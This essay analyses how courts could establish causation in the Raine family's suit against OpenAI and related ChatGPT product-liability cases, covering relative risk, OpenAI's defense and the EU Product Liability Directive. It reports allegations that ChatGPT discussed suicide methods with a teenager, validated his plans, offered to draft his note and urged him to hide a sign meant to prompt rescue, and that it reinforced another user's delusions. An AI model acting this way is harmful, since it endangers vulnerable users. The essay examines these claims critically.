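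These results make it plausible that ChatGPT could contribute to a suicide, since Adam's conversations were very long. But a court would still have to infer how often such hazardous answers lead to a death.

### The attributable fraction

If researchers did have a relative risk, they could estimate how many of the injuries among users were due to the product. Suppose that 100 people in a large group of non-users suffer an injury, compared with 140 in an equally large and otherwise similar group of users. The relative risk (RR) is 1.4. The users have 40 extra injuries out of 140, or 29%. This share is the attributable fraction:

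attributable fraction = (RR − 1) ÷ RR

| Relative risk | Injuries among users, if non-users have 100 | Extra injuries | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 140 | 40 | 29% |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 3 | 300 | 200 | 67% |

In American civil cases, a plaintiff generally has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. The attributable fraction exceeds 50% only when the relative risk exceeds 2, so some courts have treated 2 as a threshold. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, a case about whether the anti-nausea drug Bendectin caused birth defects, a federal appeals court ruled in 1995 that the families' statistical evidence had to show that the drug more than doubled the risk. Other courts treat a relative risk of 2 as one consideration among several. A plaintiff with a lower figure may still succeed if other evidence rules out the main alternative causes.

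The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have long objected to treating the attributable fraction as the probability that a product caused one person's injury, because the fraction reflects only the net increase in injuries. Suppose the product in the first row caused 60 injuries and prevented 20 others, perhaps by persuading some users to get help. There would still be 140 injuries, but the product would have caused 60 of them, or 43%, rather than the 29% given by the attributable fraction. A product could also make injuries happen sooner without changing the total by the end of the study. The attributable fraction would then be zero, even if the product had affected every case.

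The fraction can also mislead because users differ. Suppose 60 of the 140 injuries were among people who used the product for hours a day, and only 20 of them would have been injured without it. The fraction is then 67% for these heavy users and zero for everyone else. A court that applied the overall figure of 29% to a heavy user would greatly understate the case against the product.

Combining users of different models causes the same problem. If half of the people in a study used a version that tripled the risk and half used a harmless one, the overall relative risk would be 2, assuming the groups were otherwise alike. The fraction would be 50% for all ChatGPT users, but 67% for users of the first version and zero for users of the second. A plaintiff therefore needs to know which version was involved, even when the evidence about causation comes from a very large study.

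### What the Raine family alleges

The Raine family has no usable relative risk, so they rely on what happened to one person. According to their complaint, Adam began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding in it about suicide by late fall. They allege that it later discussed methods with him, validated his plans and offered to draft his suicide note. They also allege that when he wanted to leave something in view so that someone would stop him, ChatGPT urged him not to. No court has yet decided whether these allegations establish that ChatGPT caused his death.

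Much of the complaint concerns changes to OpenAI's rules for the model. TIME reports that guidelines from July 2022 required ChatGPT to refuse conversations about self-harm, and that in May 2024 OpenAI told it not to "change or quit the conversation". The family alleges that in February 2025 OpenAI also moved suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section on risky situations. The newer rules still prohibited the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm.

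The 2022 rule may have been narrower than the family claims. In their complaint, they describe it as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the text they quote covers content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. A teenager who wrote that he felt hopeless might not have triggered a refusal even under that rule.

The family alleges that Adam's use of ChatGPT rose sharply after the February change. The table combines figures from the complaint and from *News Alert* (2025), a press summary of the complaint.

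| Alleged measure | Before February 12, 2025 | After February 12, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chats per day | A few dozen (January) | 200 (March), 300 (April) |
| Chats with self-harm language | 1.6% (January) | 11% (March), 17% (April) |
| Time per day | Under an hour (December) | Nearly four hours (March) |
| Messages flagged for self-harm per week | 2–3 (December) | More than 20 (April) |

The two measures of self-harm content can't be counts of the same thing. Self-harm language in 17% of 300 daily chats would mean about 51 chats a day, or 357 a week, whereas OpenAI's software flagged a little over 20 messages a week. The family may have used a much broader definition than the software. The 300 may also describe his busiest days, because elsewhere the complaint mentions more than 300 messages "in a single day". Both measures rose considerably, but a court would need to know how the family's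 lawyers counted before relying on the size of the increase.

OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages over the whole period, including 181 with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags are therefore stronger evidence of a sustained pattern than of what any one message meant.

### Before and after in one person

The family's figures compare one person before and after the change, with no control group. Such a comparison can be persuasive when the person was stable for a long time beforehand and changed immediately afterward. Adam wasn't stable before February 12, since by the family's own account ChatGPT was already discussing suicide methods with him in January. The published figures also omit the weeks just before and after the change, so they can't show whether the increase began in January or late February.

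His condition could have been getting worse for other reasons, leading him both to use ChatGPT more and to write more about suicide. His increased use would then be partly a sign of his illness rather than its cause. Both explanations can also be true, since someone in distress may turn to a chatbot that then deepens the distress.

OpenAI also updated GPT-4o in late January and late March 2025, and ChatGPT's memory feature stored more information about Adam as he used it. Any of these changes could have affected ChatGPT's replies. The February document was a set of published rules that OpenAI uses in training, so the model's behavior may not have changed on the same day as the rules.

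The May 2024 change cannot be tested this way because it came about four months before Adam began using ChatGPT regularly, so there is no earlier period of regular use under the old rule to compare.

OpenAI has the data to make a better comparison by counting the messages flagged for self-harm each day among many teenagers who were already using ChatGPT before February 2025. If the count jumped when the model began to follow the new rules, the family's explanation would be much stronger. If it rose only for Adam, his own circumstances would be a more likely explanation. The family alleges that OpenAI's internal data showed a sharp rise in mental health crises after the May 2024 change, but it does so "on information and belief", meaning it doesn't yet have the data.

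To isolate the effect of the rules on the model, OpenAI could train two copies of the same version, one with the old rules and one with the new, and send each Adam's messages many times. A large difference between the copies' replies would show that the rules changed them. It would take further evidence to show that different replies would have saved his life.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025 and denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. Claims Journal (2025) reports that OpenAI cited Adam's statements to ChatGPT that he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. The complaint also says he told ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. Both filings therefore include evidence that he was at risk before ChatGPT existed.

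The family alleges that ChatGPT's defects were a "substantial factor" in Adam's death, which is California's usual test for causation. A substantial factor must contribute more than trivially to the harm but need not be its only cause, so an earlier illness doesn't by itself determine whether ChatGPT was one. OpenAI would have a strong defense if it could show that Adam would have died in the same way without ChatGPT. Showing only that he was already at high risk would be a weaker defense, because a bad answer may harm a vulnerable person most.

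OpenAI also says that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. If each referral answered a different flagged message, 100 referrals would cover about 27% of the 377 flagged messages. Fortune (2025) reports that ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not. The referrals are good evidence that the safeguards sometimes worked, but they don't show that the other answers were safe, because a chatbot can give a helpline number in one message and harmful advice in the next.

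The family's word counts are just as hard to interpret. The family alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did. The count would include any reply that urged him to call a suicide helpline, and chatbots tend to write much longer messages than their users.

OpenAI argues that Adam and other people share responsibility. 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* reports that the company said Adam had failed to heed warnings and had tried to get around its safeguards, and that others had failed to respond to his obvious distress. Edelson objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT in the way the company had programmed it to act.

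The individual exchanges may be more useful to a court than any of these totals. If ChatGPT did persuade Adam to hide a sign that he wanted someone to find, it may have removed a particular chance of rescue. Specific technical advice could connect the product to how he died, but would be weaker evidence about whether he would otherwise have lived. OpenAI says in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint quoted his chats selectively and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal. A reader would need the messages around each disputed exchange to judge that objection. In a December update to the post, OpenAI says that the family chose to keep only some of the transcripts sealed.

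### The coordinated California cases

In February 2026, a California judge combined the Raine case with 11 others as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, No. 5431. OpenAI supported the move and the Raine family opposed it, according to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re* (2026). The order paused all 12 cases until a judge was assigned to manage them. It did not decide whether ChatGPT had caused any of the injuries.

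Coordinating the cases makes sense for general causation, since the plaintiffs who asked for it say their cases involve the same product and even the same version. Plaintiffs still have to show specific causation from each person's history. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), five of the eight cases in the original request concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, and the other three involve surviving users. A dozen cases also can't provide a relative risk, because they include only people to whom something bad happened.

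One of the 12 cases shows that a single set of conversations can raise separate questions of causation. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT reinforced his delusions. A suit on behalf of her estate is part of the coordinated proceeding, while his estate is suing in federal court. Legal Newsline reports that Judge Richard Seeborg let the federal suit continue in April 2026, partly because whether ChatGPT caused her death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused his suicide. If ChatGPT encouraged him to believe that his mother was spying on him, that might explain why he attacked her but not why he killed himself.

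The group of cases is likely to grow. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI said in late February that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more. Bernard and Hendrix counted five new private complaints against OpenAI in one week of October. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes one on behalf of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide and who, according to the suit, had no history of mental health problems. If that is correct, OpenAI couldn't give his family the answer it gave the Raines. But he could still have had an illness that nobody had noticed.

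KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (December 1, 2026) reports that the families are still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. The courts may first have to decide whether product liability law applies. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) notes that OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" rather than a product.

An earlier case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, ended without a ruling on causation. According to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, a federal court in Florida allowed the main claims against the maker of Character.AI to proceed, but the parties settled before the court reached the merits.

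### Would another chatbot have answered the same way?

A company could argue that an injured user would have received the same answers from a competitor's model. How much this substitution problem matters depends on who is asking whether the company's model caused the harm.

A regulator deciding whether to withdraw a product needs to know what the product's users would do without it. Suppose product A causes 100 injuries a year. If 60% of its users moved to product B, which adds half as much risk per user, B would cause 30 more injuries and the withdrawal would prevent 70. If everyone moved to an equally dangerous competitor, the withdrawal would prevent none. A would still have caused the original 100 injuries in the ordinary sense, just as a driver who hits a pedestrian is responsible even if the next car would have hit him too.

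A court deciding an individual case usually focuses more on whether the company could have made its own product safer. The Raine family argues that OpenAI could have ended conversations about suicide automatically, because ChatGPT already refused some requests for copyrighted material that way. On this view, the relevant comparison is between GPT-4o and a safer version of it, and a competitor's chatbot matters mainly as evidence that the safer version was feasible. But ending the conversation may not have been safer, since a person in crisis might take it as a rejection.

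In the CCDH test, Claude refused most requests related to violence, while Perplexity refused none. These results don't show how either chatbot would have answered Adam, because his conversations concerned a different danger and lasted for months.

Investigators could send the user's messages to rival models from the same period and compare the replies. If GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 30% of them and the rivals to 3%, that would weaken the argument that any chatbot would have done the same. But he wrote those messages in response to GPT-4o. If a chatbot had answered him differently in December, he might have written something else in January or stopped using it. The test is therefore more reliable for his first messages about suicide than for his last.

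### How the new European rules help claimants

The European Union has made it easier to bring such claims. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market from December 9, 2026, and explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. OpenAI's argument about services would therefore be much less useful there. Compensation can cover death, physical injury and medically recognized damage to psychological health.

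Claimants normally still have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but they don't have to prove that the company was careless. The directive also gives them access to evidence and allows courts to presume some of what they would otherwise have to prove.

If a claimant presents enough facts to make a claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must consider the protection of trade secrets. For a chatbot, the evidence could include the log that identifies the model. If the company doesn't comply, the court may presume that its product was defective.

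The directive sets out several situations in which a court presumes part of the case:

| What the court presumes | When |
|---|---|
| The product was defective | The company fails to disclose relevant evidence |
| The product was defective | It broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred |
| The product was defective | An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use |
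| The defect caused the damage | The product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect |
| Either or both | Technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that the point is likely |

The last presumption could be especially important for AI. The directive's introduction gives the example of a causal link that a claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. Under the presumption, a family wouldn't have to show how the model's weights produced a particular sentence, but it would still have to show that the defect or the causal link was likely. The company could then try to rebut the presumption. In a case like Raine's, OpenAI could use the same evidence of earlier illness to do so.

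General causation still matters because a court can presume that a defect caused the damage only if that kind of damage is typical of the defect. It is easier to call an electric shock typical of bad wiring than to call suicide typical of a flattering chatbot. Studies of large groups could help establish that a harm is typical of a defect, even if they couldn't settle any individual case.

The directive partly solves the problem of products that contain another company's model. A claimant can sue both the maker of the finished product and the supplier of a defective component, and each can be liable for the full damage. An app maker therefore can't avoid liability just by blaming the model inside its app. Open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product can still be liable.

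A court can reduce a company's liability if the injured person was at fault, but not because a third party also contributed to the damage. OpenAI's argument that other people failed to respond would therefore help it less than its argument about Adam's own conduct, though a court might hesitate to find fault in a child who was ill.

The starting date is another reason to identify the model. The 1985 directive still applies to products already on the market by then, but a product counts as new if the company substantially modifies it, including through a software update. If a chatbot that first appeared in 2024 injures someone in 2027, the parties may have to establish which model was running, when the company last changed it, and whether that change was substantial.
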